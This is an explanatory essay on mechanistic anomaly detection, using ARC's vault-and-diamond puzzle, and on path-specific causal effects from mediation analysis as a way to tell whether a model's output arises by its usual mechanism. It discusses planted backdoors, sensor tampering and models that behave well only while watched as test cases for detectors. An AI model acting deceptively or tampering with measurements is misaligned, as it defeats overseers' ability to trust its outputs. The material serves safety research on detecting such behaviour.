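# Deciding whether a model behaves well for the same reason, using path-specific causal effects

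## What it means for a model to answer for the usual reason

Mechanistic anomaly detection is the problem of telling when a trained model produces an output by a different internal process from the one it uses on trusted inputs, even if the output looks ordinary. The usual example is a diamond in a vault. Cameras point at the diamond, and a machine-learning model predicts what they will see over the next hour. When the model predicts a picture of the diamond, it is usually because the diamond will stay where it is. Occasionally, it predicts the same picture because a robber will tamper with the cameras or replace the diamond with a fake. Someone who sees only the predicted picture can't tell these cases apart.

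The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on the theory of AI alignment, set this puzzle in its 2021 report *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. ARC was worried about software that plans by searching through possible actions and picking those whose predicted camera images look good. Some actions look good because they keep the diamond safe and others because they blind the cameras, and ranking actions by their predicted images does not favor the ones that keep the diamond safe. *Benchmarks for measurement tampering detection* later described a dataset based on the vault, in which snippets of code modify a Python list called "vault" that starts out holding a Diamond object, and a language model learns to predict the resulting measurements.

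*Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (Paul Christiano, 2022), which reports joint work with Mark Xu, suggests finding out why the diamond appears on camera when nobody has tampered with anything, then checking whether that explanation still applies to each new input. A detector trained to recognize tampering could miss methods that robbers invent later. Normally the image stays the same because light keeps bouncing off the same stable arrangement of atoms. If a robber swaps in a fake between two video frames, the image stays the same because the robber studied the diamond and built something that reflects light in the same way. The explanation would still be different if the replica were perfect down to the last atom. Atoms ordinarily stay put because small disturbances can't dislodge them, but here an enormous disturbance happened to leave everything as it was.

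### The problem stated formally

Christiano also states the problem generally, without the vault. Let f be the function that runs the model on an input and returns a real number measuring some property of its output, such as how strongly it predicts that the diamond will appear safe. Let D be the trusted set, meaning inputs on which people are confident that the model behaves well and does so by an acceptable mechanism. A mechanism is the chain of internal causes by which an input produces an output. On D the value of f varies around an average, E[f]. For a new input x*, the question is how much of the difference f(x*) − E[f] comes from the mechanisms that explain the variation on D, and how much comes from something new.

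An invented example shows why the question is about shares. Suppose f is the sum of two internal terms, a for "the diamond is there" and b for "someone has rigged the cameras". On D, a is 1 in 60% of cases and 0 in the rest, while b is always 0, so E[f] = 0.6. On x*, a is 0 and b is 1, so f(x*) = 1, the same value f has on every trusted input where the diamond stays. The difference from the average is only 0.4, but it is the sum of −0.6 from a and +1 from b, which never varied on D.

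A real network's output is rarely a simple sum. If the output is 1 whenever either a or b is 1, subtraction no longer divides the credit between them, and "comes from" needs a definition. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) ask a yes-or-no question instead of measuring shares of credit. Given a trained network and a trusted set, they ask whether the output on a test input comes from normal mechanisms consistent with that set or from mechanisms absent from it. Answers to this question are easier to score, but it still requires a definition of "comes from".

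Erik Jenner wrote in *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection* (2024) that there was no generally accepted definition of an anomalous mechanism, and that finding one was arguably the biggest part of the problem. There was still no such definition by mid-2026, when an ARC researcher wrote in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* that nobody had turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture and that the subject was "mostly on the back burner" there. Christiano, who returned to run ARC in 2026, still entertains the underlying idea in a footnote to *Returning to ARC*, but expects the bottleneck to be finding explanations of model behaviour at all. Other researchers have built detectors without a definition, though *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) found none that worked across all models and tasks.

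### Odd inputs, odd outputs and odd mechanisms

In a 2023 interview with Daniel Filan, Xu illustrated ordinary anomaly detection with a factory that measures its widgets and refuses to sell any that lie more than a few standard deviations from the average on two or more measurements. This works when the fault affects something one can measure. Xu is concerned with faults that no measurement reveals. In the extreme case, the readings from every camera and other sensor show nothing wrong.

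A model can handle an unusual input using its usual mechanism. Suppose a model has learned to add, and someone gives it two numbers larger than any in its training data. The input and the answer are both new, but if the model adds the numbers with the algorithm it has always used, Xu wouldn't want a detector to flag it. Christiano points out that a model might also handle an innocuous input in an anomalous way, which a detector that checks only for strange inputs would miss.

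Christiano gives a clear example from number theory in the comments under the post. A quick test of whether n is prime is to take a number x and check whether xⁿ and x leave the same remainder when divided by n. Every prime passes, but so do certain composite numbers, called Carmichael numbers, the smallest of which is 561 = 3 × 11 × 17. 561 looks like any other three-digit number, and it gets the test's usual answer for a prime, but it passes for a different reason than primes do.

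Here mathematicians can separate the two reasons, since a small change to the test stops Carmichael numbers from fooling it. Christiano knew of no case where two clearly distinct mechanisms lacked an efficient method for telling them apart, and he asked readers for counterexamples. This is encouraging, but the pattern comes from a handful of examples in which somebody already understood both mechanisms. One of the examples also shows that such a method can exist but be hard to find. If a program that computes "A or B" is cryptographically obfuscated, undoing the obfuscation would still allow someone to tell A from B, but it is hard to work out how to do that from the scrambled program.

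### Backdoors as a test case

To test a detector, researchers need examples where they know that two mechanisms exist and which one produced a given output. They can get these from a backdoor, a behaviour that someone trains into a model and that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Keenan and colleagues illustrate this with an image classifier that answers "airplane" when the picture has the features of an airplane, and also when it contains a checkerboard pattern. The model routinely gives the label "airplane", so nobody could spot the fault from the label without knowing what the picture shows.

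In Christiano's version, someone trains f to perform its task on D and also to give large values on a second set of inputs, with a backdoor that barely affects f's behavior on D. The detector must then determine whether f's output on a new input is large because of the backdoor. Anyone can build such a case, even in a tiny model, and whoever planted the trigger can easily check the detector's answers because they know which inputs contain it. Detection becomes quite hard if the defender must commit to a method before the attacker chooses the backdoor, but it is still much easier than searching a model for a hidden trigger without ever seeing an input that contains it.

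An obvious objection to backdoors is that they are artificial. Researchers use them partly because, as Keenan and colleagues note, nobody can reliably obtain models that reason deceptively in natural settings. Jenner points out that backdoors may mislead because somebody explicitly trained the backdoored model to misbehave, whereas a model that behaves well only while watched would misbehave without having been trained to. Further training on trusted data is a decent defence against a backdoor, but it makes no sense against the second kind of model, whose trusted data is just its normal training data. ARC proved theorems about backdoors partly because of the analogy with deceptive alignment, and accepts in *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* (2024) that the strength of the analogy limits what the theorems show about deceptive alignment.

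Christiano also wanted tests on mechanisms that nobody planted. When a language model writes a story, a character may get a factual question wrong because the model doesn't know the answer, or because the model assumes the character wouldn't know it. Distinguishing these is closer to the vault problem than tests on planted mechanisms are, but it's harder to score because nobody knows the correct explanation for each wrong answer.

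### Reasons in the weights and reasons in the world

The predictor's training history explains why it shows a stable diamond, but it explains the tampered case equally well, so it doesn't help distinguish the two. People trained the predictor to match reality, and real diamonds stay put. Christiano calls this the teleological explanation. The same training also taught the model to predict what cameras will show, and rigged cameras show a diamond.

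The mechanistic explanation uses the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and the properties of the inputs to show why the model's computation gives this pattern of predictions. It leaves out the training history, which isn't needed because a model with given weights computes the same thing on a given input however it got those weights. Models whose predictions agree can have different mechanistic explanations. For example, one predictor might treat objects as basic items that persist by assumption, while another might simulate atoms and photons, so that a diamond's persistence is a complicated consequence of the physics.

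Such an explanation doesn't have to be readable by a person. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) allows for flagging actions that a model takes for abnormal reasons even when nobody has a satisfactory description of those reasons. Flagging them does require confidence about what counts as a single mechanism within the network.

Ramana Kumar replied to Christiano that the reason for the picture in the world is different from the reason in the weights. In the world, the reason is that a diamond sat in front of working cameras. In the weights, it is that certain circuits turned the input into a picture of a diamond. If those circuits never tracked the persistence of objects, and only did something similar on the trusted inputs, they might work as usual on a strange enough input even with the diamond gone, and the detector would not flag the change. Christiano doubted that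 this could happen and asked for a concrete example that specified what in the world keeps the picture stable and which circuits would cover both that event and the ordinary one. Vikrant Varma offered two sketches, but Christiano thought one was harmless and the other too vague to judge. The objection therefore has no worked example, Christiano's response has no proof, and a test that looks inside a model can only establish the reason in the weights.

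### Networks as causal graphs

A neural network is a graph of computations. Numbers go in, each unit combines some of the numbers before it, and the last units give the output. The intermediate values for a particular input are the network's activations. The graph can have a node for every neuron or, more coarsely, a node for every layer.

This makes a network a structural causal model, which is a set of variables, each computed by a function from its direct causes and possibly noise. Suhr, Kaltenpoth and Vreeken (2026), in *Root Cause Analysis of Measurement and Mechanistic Anomalies*, write this as X = f(Pa, U), where Pa stands for the direct causes of X (its "parents" in the graph) and U for the noise. A neural network's code and weights specify both the functions and which variables directly cause which, whereas someone who studies a factory or a disease usually has to estimate the functions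 and argue about the causal links.

An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value instead of letting its causes determine it. This may change variables downstream but not those upstream. A counterfactual is a claim about what would have happened on a particular occasion had some variable been different. Counterfactuals about the world are hard to establish because we have to infer the noise from what did happen, then hold it fixed while we change the variable and recompute the outcome. In a network that uses no randomness, the input determines every activation, so there is no noise to infer. We can find the counterfactual output by running the model again on the same input with one activation overwritten.

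Christiano's smallest example of two mechanisms is the circuit that outputs 1 if A is 1 or B is 1. Read A as "the diamond stays" and B as "someone rigs the cameras":

| | A | B | Output | Output with B set to 0 | Output with A set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted input | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| New input | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The two outputs agree, and the interventions pull them apart.

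Suhr and colleagues use the same kind of reasoning on faults in physical systems. Suppose X causes Y, Y causes Z, and one recorded value of Y is far from what X predicts. If Z fits the recorded value, the process that produces Y really changed, and the change affected Z. If Z fits the value that X predicted, a sensor probably misread Y. They call the first case a "mechanistic anomaly" and the second a "measurement anomaly". These terms can be confusing because both describe the physical system, while Christiano's "mechanistic anomaly" describes how the predictor arrives at its picture of the world. Camera tampering would be a measurement anomaly in their sense but a mechanistic anomaly in his. Their analysis also has a limit that applies here. If nothing is downstream of Y and both faults would produce the same spread of odd values, the data can't distinguish them. To find the origin of an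 odd value at the end of a chain, one has to look at how the variables along the chain relate to each other.

### Why paths

Comparing which parts of the network are active on trusted inputs and on x* is not enough, because a part can be active without affecting the output, and different mechanisms can share parts. Christiano expected that honest and strategic answers from the same model would involve the same components but differ in which influences pass through them. Causal paths, which are chains of arrows from the input to the output, capture this difference. In the vault, one path runs from the diamond to the picture and another from the tampering to the picture. An intervention can block one path and leave the other open, so we can test the claim that an output arrived by a certain path, and the size of the change measures how much arrived that way.

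Paths also let us specify which part of a mechanism has to stay the same. Filan asked Xu about an AI that has always protected the diamond with the same sort of plan, until the devil appears and the AI can keep the diamond only by beating him at chess. Xu conceded that this was probably a different mechanism. But the new part is upstream of the diamond, and Xu wanted the diamond to appear on camera for the normal reason, whatever the reason it was there. The comparison should therefore cover the path from the diamond to the picture and ignore how the AI kept the diamond safe. We can specify that path by naming its arrows in a causal graph, which we couldn't do with only an input and an output.

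## Direct, indirect and path-specific effects defined

To say how much of an output arrived along one path, we must define the effect a path carries. Mediation analysis, the branch of causal inference that splits an effect among paths, developed such definitions for questions in medicine and social science. In a standard example, a birth-control pill may cause thrombosis (blood clots), but it also prevents pregnancy, which makes thrombosis more likely. The pill's overall effect on thrombosis therefore depends on how likely the women taking it are to become pregnant. The direct effect excludes the route through pregnancy and reflects a stable biological relationship, so Pearl (2001), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, considers it more useful for scientific explanation.

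### Four effects of the same change

Let X be the cause, Y the outcome and M a mediator, meaning a variable on a causal path from X to Y. Suppose X changes from a reference value x* to a new value x. M(x) is the value M takes when an intervention sets X to x, and Y(x, m) is the value Y takes when interventions set X to x and M to m. If we set only X and let M respond, the outcome is Y(x, M(x)), or Y(x) for short.

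We also need outcomes that mix the two settings. Y(x, M(x*)) is the value Y would take if X were x while M had the value it would have had under x*. Such an expression is a nested counterfactual, because one "what if" sits inside another. Robins and Greenland (1992), in *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects*, used nested counterfactuals to separate the direct effects of an exposure from those relayed through an intermediate variable. Pearl later expressed the idea in terms of causal graphs. The four basic effects are:

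- The total effect, TE = Y(x) − Y(x*), is the change in the outcome when X changes and everything downstream responds.
- The controlled direct effect, CDE(m) = Y(x, m) − Y(x*, m), is the change in the outcome when X changes while an intervention holds M at a chosen value m.
- The natural direct effect, NDE = Y(x, M(x*)) − Y(x*), is the change in the outcome when X changes but M keeps the value it had under the reference.
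- The natural indirect effect, NIE = Y(x*, M(x)) − Y(x*), is the change in the outcome when X stays at the reference but M takes the value it would have had under the change.

Effects vary from person to person, so researchers usually average them over a population. A controlled effect assigns everyone the same m, whereas a natural effect lets each person keep their own M(x*). Weinberger points out in *Path-Specific Effects* that two populations with the same average value of the mediator can therefore have different direct effects. For a network without randomness, we can compute the effects for one input without averaging.

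### Choosing the mediator's value or leaving it alone

Pearl calls the controlled effect prescriptive and the natural effect descriptive, and illustrates the contrast with a drug that gives some patients headaches. Those patients tend to take aspirin, which may strengthen or weaken the drug's effect on the disease. For both effects, we ask whether an untreated patient would improve if treated while their aspirin intake is held fixed. We hold it at a level picked in advance for the controlled effect, and at whatever the patient takes now, without treatment, for the natural effect.

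A doctor deciding whether to encourage aspirin during treatment needs the drug's controlled direct effects, with aspirin and without it. A manufacturer who wants to remove the headache side effect needs the average natural direct effect, because the plan removes only the drug's influence on headaches. Patients would still take aspirin for their own various reasons, so no uniform dose represents their behavior. Setting "headache" to zero for everyone would also be wrong, because people get headaches from other causes.

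Pearl also describes the natural effect as attributional, meaning that it concerns whether an observed improvement came from the treatment itself or from the extra aspirin that treated patients take. Why a network gave a particular output is the same kind of question. The rest of the network already has values on the reference input, and we want to know what one path added to them.

### Why no fixed value isolates an indirect effect

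Holding M constant cuts the path through M and leaves only the direct arrow from X to Y, so the effect that remains is the controlled direct effect. To isolate the indirect effect in the same way, we would have to cut the direct arrow and leave the path through M open. We can't do this because the direct arrow has no variable on it to hold constant, and holding X constant stops its effect along both paths. The controlled direct effect therefore has no indirect counterpart. As late as 2000, Pearl thought the concept of an indirect effect lacked operational meaning.

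The natural indirect effect avoids the problem by keeping X at its reference value and setting M to the value it would have if X changed. Pearl applies this to hiring, with an applicant's sex as X, their qualifications as M and the hiring decision as Y, and takes men as the reference. The natural direct effect is the expected change in the hiring of men if employers treated men's applications as though women had sent them. The natural indirect effect is the expected change if men instead had the qualifications that women have. A law that forbids employers to ask about sex disables the direct arrow from X to Y if nothing else reveals the applicant's sex, so any remaining difference in hiring must come through qualifications.

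Weinberger notes that the difficulty goes away if every path has a mediator on it, because we can then isolate any path by intervening on the others. In that case, whether an effect is "direct" or "indirect" depends only on which variables the graph includes. An arrow in a coarse graph may become a chain in a finer one.

### The patient who takes aspirin only if treated

Pearl imagines a patient who takes aspirin if and only if treated, and for whom the treatment works only with aspirin. Here X = 1 means treatment, M = 1 means aspirin and Y = 1 means recovery, with no treatment as the reference. Then M = X and, if aspirin does nothing by itself, Y is 1 only when X and M are both 1.

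| Effect | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Total | Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 0) | 1 |
| Controlled direct, no aspirin | Y(1, 0) − Y(0, 0) | 0 |
| Controlled direct, with aspirin | Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 1) | 1 |
| Natural direct | Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0, M(0)) = Y(1, 0) − Y(0, 0) | 0 |
| Natural indirect | Y(0, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0)) = Y(0, 1) − Y(0, 0) | 0 |

The treatment cures the patient, but both natural effects are zero because the patient stays ill if they get the treatment without a change in their aspirin intake, or take the aspirin without the treatment. We also can't measure the aspirin's contribution by subtracting a controlled direct effect from the total effect, because the difference is 1 or 0 depending on which aspirin level we choose.

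The same thing could happen inside a network. If an output depends on two signals arriving together, each path can have zero effect on its own. The network may therefore use a path even when that path's effect is zero, and a detector that computed only these two effects would miss the mechanism.

### How the effects add up

The total effect always equals the natural direct effect minus the natural indirect effect of the reverse change. To see this, add and subtract the mixed outcome Y(x, M(x*)):

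TE = [Y(x, M(x*)) − Y(x*, M(x*))] + [Y(x, M(x)) − Y(x, M(x*))]

The left bracket is the natural direct effect. The right bracket changes M while X stays at x. If X instead moved from x to x*, the reference would be x, and the natural indirect effect would be Y(x, M(x*)) − Y(x, M(x)), the right bracket with its sign flipped. The total effect is therefore the natural direct effect minus the natural indirect effect of the reverse change. For the aspirin patient, the reverse indirect effect is found by starting with a treated, recovered person and taking away only the aspirin. Recovery falls from 1 to 0, so this effect is −1. The direct effect is 0, so the total effect is 0 − (−1) = 1. By the same argument, the total effect also equals the natural indirect effect minus the natural direct effect of the reverse change.

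In an additive system the reverse change has exactly the opposite effect, so the formula reduces to TE = NDE + NIE. An interaction breaks this. Take M = k + aX and Y = bM + cX + hXM, where the last term is the interaction, and let X go from 0 to 1. Then:

- NDE = c + hk
- NIE = ab
- TE = c + hk + ab + ah

The amount ah is the mediated interaction, which is part of neither natural effect. It is nonzero only when X changes M (a is not 0) and M alters X's effect on Y (h is not 0). For the aspirin patient, a = h = 1 and every other parameter is 0, so the mediated interaction is the entire total effect. The direct effect also depends on the state of the other path, because it contains k, the mediator's value under the reference.

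Robins and Greenland called the effects that exclude the mediated interaction "pure" and those that include it "total". Daniel, De Stavola and colleagues (2015) write in *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* that choosing between pure and total effects assigns the interaction to one path or the other, and that this choice is somewhat arbitrary in many contexts. Pearl's natural effects are the pure ones, but Steen and Vansteelandt (2018), in *Graphical models for mediation analysis*, use "natural indirect effect" for Y(x) − Y(x, M(x*)), which includes the interaction. For the aspirin patient, that quantity is 1, while Pearl's is 0. Here the term always has Pearl's meaning.

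Weinberger calls the pure effects "sufficient" and the ones that include the interaction "necessary", and links them to questions different people would ask. A woman who doesn't take the pill may ask what its chemistry would do to her if her chance of pregnancy stayed the same. She is asking about the sufficient direct effect. A woman who does take it may ask what would have happened without it, again with no change in her chance of pregnancy. She is asking about the necessary direct effect. When either path alone would bring about the outcome, adding the two sufficient effects counts the outcome twice. The same problem arises with redundant causes.

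For these reasons Weinberger thinks it is misleading to talk of decomposing a total effect into each path's contribution. A path-specific effect is the effect a particular change would have if only that path transmitted it. *Path-Specific Discrimination* (Weinberger, 2022) applies this to studies of race, where a change from black to white and a change from white to black correspond to distinct effects, so a path's "contribution" is ambiguous until we specify which change we mean. This seems right. Path-specific effects can still be useful for comparing mechanisms, but a comparison between two inputs has to use the same reference and the same version of the effect for both.

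### Effects along chosen paths

With several mediators, "direct" and "indirect" don't distinguish all the effects we may want to study. Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005), in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, give the example of AZT, a harsh drug for AIDS patients that can cause pneumonia and severe headaches. Doctors treat the pneumonia with antibiotics, and patients take painkillers for the headaches. In their graph, everything except the headaches affects survival directly. Someone who suspects that antibiotics and AZT interact badly might ask how AZT would affect survival if antibiotic use were the same as it would have been without AZT. Answering this means blocking the arrow from antibiotics to survival and leaving all the others open. The resulting effect is neither the natural direct effect nor the natural indirect effect.

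Avin and colleagues use a construction from Pearl's paper that covers any such choice:

1. Choose a subgraph g, the set of arrows that may pass on the change.
2. Work out the value every variable has in the original model when X = x*.
3. Modify each variable's function so that a direct cause linked to it by an arrow in g supplies its current value, while every other direct cause supplies its reference value from step 2.
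4. In the modified model, compute Y with X = x and subtract Y with X = x*.

The path-specific effect for g is the total effect in the modified model. It equals the natural direct effect if g contains only the arrow from X to Y, and the natural indirect effect if g contains every arrow except that one.

We can illustrate the steps with invented numbers on a graph that Pearl uses. Let Z = 2X, W = 3Z + X and Y = Z + 5W, and let X go from 0 to 1. Under the reference, every variable is 0. To find the effect along X → Z → W → Y, we use the reference value 0 for the arrows X → W and Z → Y, which are outside g. Then Z = 2, W = 3 × 2 + 0 = 6 and Y = 0 + 5 × 6 = 30. The same procedure gives 2 for the path X → Z → Y and 5 for X → W → Y. In the unmodified model, Y goes from 0 to 37, which equals the sum of the three effects because the equations are linear.

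This calculation uses Z = 2 in the function for W and Z = 0 in the function for Y. An ordinary intervention on Z can't do that, because it gives Z a single value for everything downstream. The calculation instead changes the input to each function without fixing Z itself. This is easy when we know the functions, but whether we can determine the answer from data when we don't know them is a separate question.

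### A circuit with two reasons for the same output

The running example is Christiano's OR circuit, with internal variables H1 and H2 in place of A and B. They copy the two entries of the input, so H1 is 1 when the diamond is present and H2 is 1 when the camera has been tampered with. The output is Y = H1 OR H2, where Y = 1 means that the model predicts a picture of the diamond. The reference input is (0,0), with no diamond and no tampering, which gives Y = 0.

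Two paths run from the input to the output, one through H1 and the other through H2. To find the effect through H1, we give H1 its value on the new input and keep H2 at its reference value of 0. For the ordinary input (1,0), this effect is (1 OR 0) − 0 = 1. To find the effect through H2, we keep H1 at its reference value of 0 and give H2 its value on the new input. For the same input, this effect is (0 OR 0) − 0 = 0. For the tampered input (0,1), the effect is 0 through H1 and 1 through H2.

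| Input | Output | Total effect | Effect through H1 | Effect through H2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,0), diamond present | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (0,1), camera tampered | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The output and the total effect are the same on both rows, and the path effects tell the rows apart. In each row the path effects sum to the total because only one of the two causes has changed from the reference, so there is nothing for it to interact with. (If both causes are present, the sum is no longer right.)

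We can block the path through H2 by shutting either the arrow into H2 or the arrow out of it, and the effect through H1 is the same either way. Avin and colleagues prove more generally that if all of a variable's outgoing arrows are shut, one can shut its incoming arrows instead without changing the effect. So two different-looking descriptions of a path may specify the same quantity. The circuit is easier than a trained network in one important respect, because we know what H1 and H2 stand for. The effects show which route the change took, and we know from the labels that one of the routes is tampering.

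### Why several mediators allow many decompositions

Daniel and colleagues looked at the effect of heavy drinking on blood pressure, through body mass index, through a liver enzyme called GGT and by other routes. Suppose a first mediator M1 affects a second mediator M2. Four paths then lead from X to Y: one direct, one through M1 alone, one through M2 alone and one through both. The general nested counterfactual has a slot for each path:

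Y(i, M1(j), M2(k, M1(l)))

Here i belongs to the direct path, j to the path through M1 alone, k to the path through M2 alone and l to the path through both. Each slot can be 0, for the reference, or 1, for the change. To measure one path's effect, we switch its slot from 0 to 1 and hold the other three fixed. Those three have 2³ = 8 possible settings, so each path has eight versions of its effect, giving 32 effects across the four paths.

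Most selections of these effects don't sum to the total. A selection does if it comes from starting with every slot at 0 and switching the slots to 1 one at a time. Each switch changes the outcome by one path's effect, and together the four switches take the outcome from its reference value to its new one. The four slots can change in 4! = 24 orders. Daniel and colleagues show that, of the 8⁴ = 4,096 ways to pick one version of each effect, exactly these 24 give a general decomposition of the total. With n ordered mediators there are 2ⁿ paths and (2ⁿ)! decompositions, so one mediator gives the two decompositions found earlier and three give 8! = 40,320. Daniel and colleagues consider it impractical to compare every version even with three mediators.

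Grouping paths reduces the number of decompositions. Opacic (2025), in *Where Do the Returns to Schooling Come From?*, explains that if we treat all the paths that first go through a given mediator as one, K ordered mediators leave K + 1 groups, which can be ordered in (K + 1)! ways. Two mediators therefore give six decompositions. Kundu, Chen and Song (2026), in *Identification, Estimation, and Inference for Sequential Causally Ordered Mediation Pathways*, choose one such decomposition and call it one valid partition among others, fundamentally dependent on the order.

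Opacic's own subject is an exception because it allows only one decomposition. Someone who hasn't finished high school can't attend college, so the earnings of a college attender without a high-school diploma are undefined, and the rival decompositions depend on mixed outcomes like this one. The same argument doesn't apply to neural networks in general, because an experimenter can overwrite an activation with any value, including one that no real input would produce.

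*Assessing Racial Disparities in Healthcare Expenditures via Mediator Distribution Shifts* is one of several works that distinguish two conventions for choosing among these versions.

In the sequential convention, as that 2025 paper describes it, one switches paths off in a fixed order, and the effects sum to the total. In the "reference-zero" convention, one activates only the path of interest and keeps the rest at the reference, as in the construction of Avin and colleagues and in the table for the circuit. This treats all paths alike, but the effects needn't sum to the total. Zhang and Bareinboim, in *Non-Parametric Path Analysis in Structural Causal Models*, object that one then can't compare the relative strengths of paths. Some researchers divide each effect by the sum of all the reference-zero effects, but Daniel and colleagues warn that the result is not a proportion of the total,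 and for the aspirin patient it is undefined because the sum is zero.

### Why every effect depends on the reference

The effects in this circuit depend on the reference input. Suppose the reference is (1,0), the ordinary situation with the diamond in place, and the new input is (0,1), where the diamond is gone and someone has rigged the camera. The output is 1 both times, so the total effect is 0. Through H1 alone, the diamond disappears but the camera is not rigged, so the effect is (0 OR 0) − 1 = −1. Through H2 alone, someone rigs the camera while the diamond is still there, so the effect is (1 OR 1) − 1 = 0, whereas it was 1 for the same new input when the reference was (0,0).

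The sequential convention is still ambiguous because the effects depend on the order of switching. If we switch H1 before H2, the output falls from 1 to 0 and then returns to 1, giving effects of −1 and +1. If we switch H2 before H1, the output stays at 1 throughout, and both effects are 0. Both pairs sum to the correct total of 0, but only the first shows that tampering made any difference.

A reference on which the output is already 1 can also hide the ordinary mechanism. If the reference is (1,0), for example, the input (1,0) has no effect along any path because nothing has changed. The reference (0,0) avoids this because it turns off both reasons for predicting the diamond. A trained network has no such obvious "off" input, so choosing a reference for one takes more care.

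Zhang and Bareinboim consider picking a baseline one of the main difficulties in analysing paths in nonlinear systems. They instead split the covariance between X and Y among the paths, but in nonlinear models their terms still depend on a chosen value of X, which they suggest drawing at random from the distribution of X. We can similarly average the effects defined here over references. Suppose the reference is (1,0) with probability 0.6 and (0,0) with probability 0.4. For the tampered input (0,1), the average effect through H1 is 0.6 × (−1) + 0.4 × 0 = −0.6, and through H2 it is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.4. These sum to −0.2, which is 0.6 less than the average total effect of 0.4. Averaging removes the need to pick a single reference, but the result still depends on the probabilities we give to the references, and the interaction between the paths remains.

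## When path-specific effects can be identified from data

The calculations so far used equations that we already knew. A researcher who studies patients has to work from data, which may not be enough to determine a path-specific effect. A causal quantity is identified if the data and the stated assumptions allow only one value for it. If two causal models fit the data equally well but give the quantity different values, it isn't identified, and a larger sample won't help because both models would fit that too.

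We can't observe the same patient both treated and untreated, but a randomized trial still identifies a drug's average total effect, because the untreated group shows how the treated group would have done on average without the drug. Natural effects are harder to identify. For the drug that causes headaches, we need Y(x, M(x*)), the outcome of a treated patient who takes as much aspirin as they would have taken untreated. To observe this, we would have to leave the patient untreated, see how much aspirin they take, then go back in time and treat them. No group in the trial combines treatment with the aspirin use of untreated patients in this way, so we can't use a group average either.

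### The mediation formula

Pearl proved in 2001 that data can still identify average natural effects under certain assumptions. For a randomized treatment, the mediation formula is:

E[Y(x, M(x*))] = Σₘ E[Y | X = x, M = m] × P(M = m | X = x*)

For each mediator value m, we take the average outcome among people who had treatment x and mediator value m, and weight it by how common m is among people who had the reference treatment x*. We add up these weighted averages, then subtract the average outcome among people who had x* to get the natural direct effect.

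In an invented trial, half of the untreated patients take aspirin. Among the treated patients, 80% of those who take aspirin recover, and 40% of those who don't take it recover. Of all untreated patients, 30% recover. The formula gives 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.6, so the natural direct effect is 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3.

Nabi and Benkeser (2026), in *Formulating Cross-World Mediation Estimands Through Single-World Mixtures*, list four assumptions that together justify the formula:

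- Consistency: someone who actually has X = x has the mediator value M(x), and if that value is m, their outcome is Y(x, m).
- Positivity: every combination of treatment and mediator value has some chance of occurring.
- No ordinary confounding: no unmeasured common cause links the treatment to the mediator or the outcome, or the mediator to the outcome.
- Cross-world independence: Y(x, m) is statistically independent of M(x*) for every m.

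The last three may hold only among people who share measured characteristics such as age. In that case, we apply the formula within each group and average the results.

The proof starts with the ordinary rules of probability, which give E[Y(x, M(x*))] as the sum over m of E[Y(x, m) | M(x*) = m] × P(M(x*) = m). Cross-world independence lets us drop the condition "M(x*) = m" from the first factor. This leaves E[Y(x, m)], which we could learn from an experiment that sets both X and M, and P(M(x*) = m), which we could learn from an experiment that sets only X. The other assumptions let us calculate both from the original data. Steen and Vansteelandt describe cross-world independence as the missing link needed to combine the two experiments.

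### Independence between different worlds

Y(x, m) belongs to a world in which the patient gets the drug, and M(x*) to a world in which they don't. If we stop assuming that the two are independent, the data from the invented trial fit any natural direct effect from 0 to 0.6. The effect is the average of Y(x, M(x*)) minus 0.3. We know that 40% of patients would recover on the drug without aspirin, but not how many of them take no aspirin when untreated. It could be anywhere from none to all of them, so they add between 0 and 0.4 to the average. We also know that 80% would recover on the drug with aspirin. Between 30% and 50% of all patients are in this group and take aspirin when untreated, which adds between 0.3 and 0.5. The average is therefore between 0.3 and 0.9, which puts the effect between 0 and 0.6. Andrews and Didelez (2020), in *Insights into the "cross-world" independence assumption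 of causal mediation analysis*, give a general formula for such bounds and recommend reporting them, because anything narrower depends on further assumptions.

Cross-world independence can fail even when there is no ordinary confounding. Andrews and Didelez imagine a study of whether knee replacement improves quality of life by making people walk faster. In their example, a gene damages natural knee joints and makes surgical wounds scar badly. The gene slows walking only in people who don't have surgery, because it can't affect an artificial joint, and it lowers quality of life through scarring only in people who have it. Within each group, the gene doesn't affect both walking speed and quality of life by separate routes, so a check for confounding finds none. But the gene links walking speed without surgery, M(0), to quality of life with surgery, Y(1, m), so cross-world independence fails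 and the mediation formula gives the wrong answer. Nobody has found a gene with all these properties, though studies have linked genes to walking speed and to scarring separately.

In *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis*, Robins, Richardson and Shpitser (2020) construct a similar case from a trial of a drug for river blindness. They show that an analyst could randomize both the treatment and the mediator and still not detect the problem.

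Whether a causal graph implies cross-world independence depends on how one interprets the graph. Pearl assumes that the noise terms of different variables are independent, and for a simple graph of X, M and Y this makes Y(x, m) and M(x*) independent too. Robins's models require independence only within a single world. Two researchers can therefore draw the same graph, agree about the result of every possible experiment, and still disagree about whether their data identify the natural direct effect.

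### The recanting witness

Even Pearl's stronger assumption isn't enough to identify some effects. In the AZT graph, pneumonia leads to antibiotics, headaches lead to painkillers, and everything except headaches affects survival directly. Avin and colleagues compare two path-specific effects of AZT on survival, one with the arrow from antibiotics to survival blocked and the other with the arrow from painkillers to survival blocked.

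Their criterion applies to any set g of open arrows. A variable R, other than X itself, is a recanting witness if:

1. a directed path of open arrows leads from X to R,
2. a directed path of open arrows leads from R to Y, and
3. another directed path from R to Y contains at least one blocked arrow.

If there is a recanting witness, even the results of every possible experiment on the variables in the graph are not enough to identify the effect. If there is no recanting witness, those results are enough, provided that no unmeasured noise term affects more than one variable.

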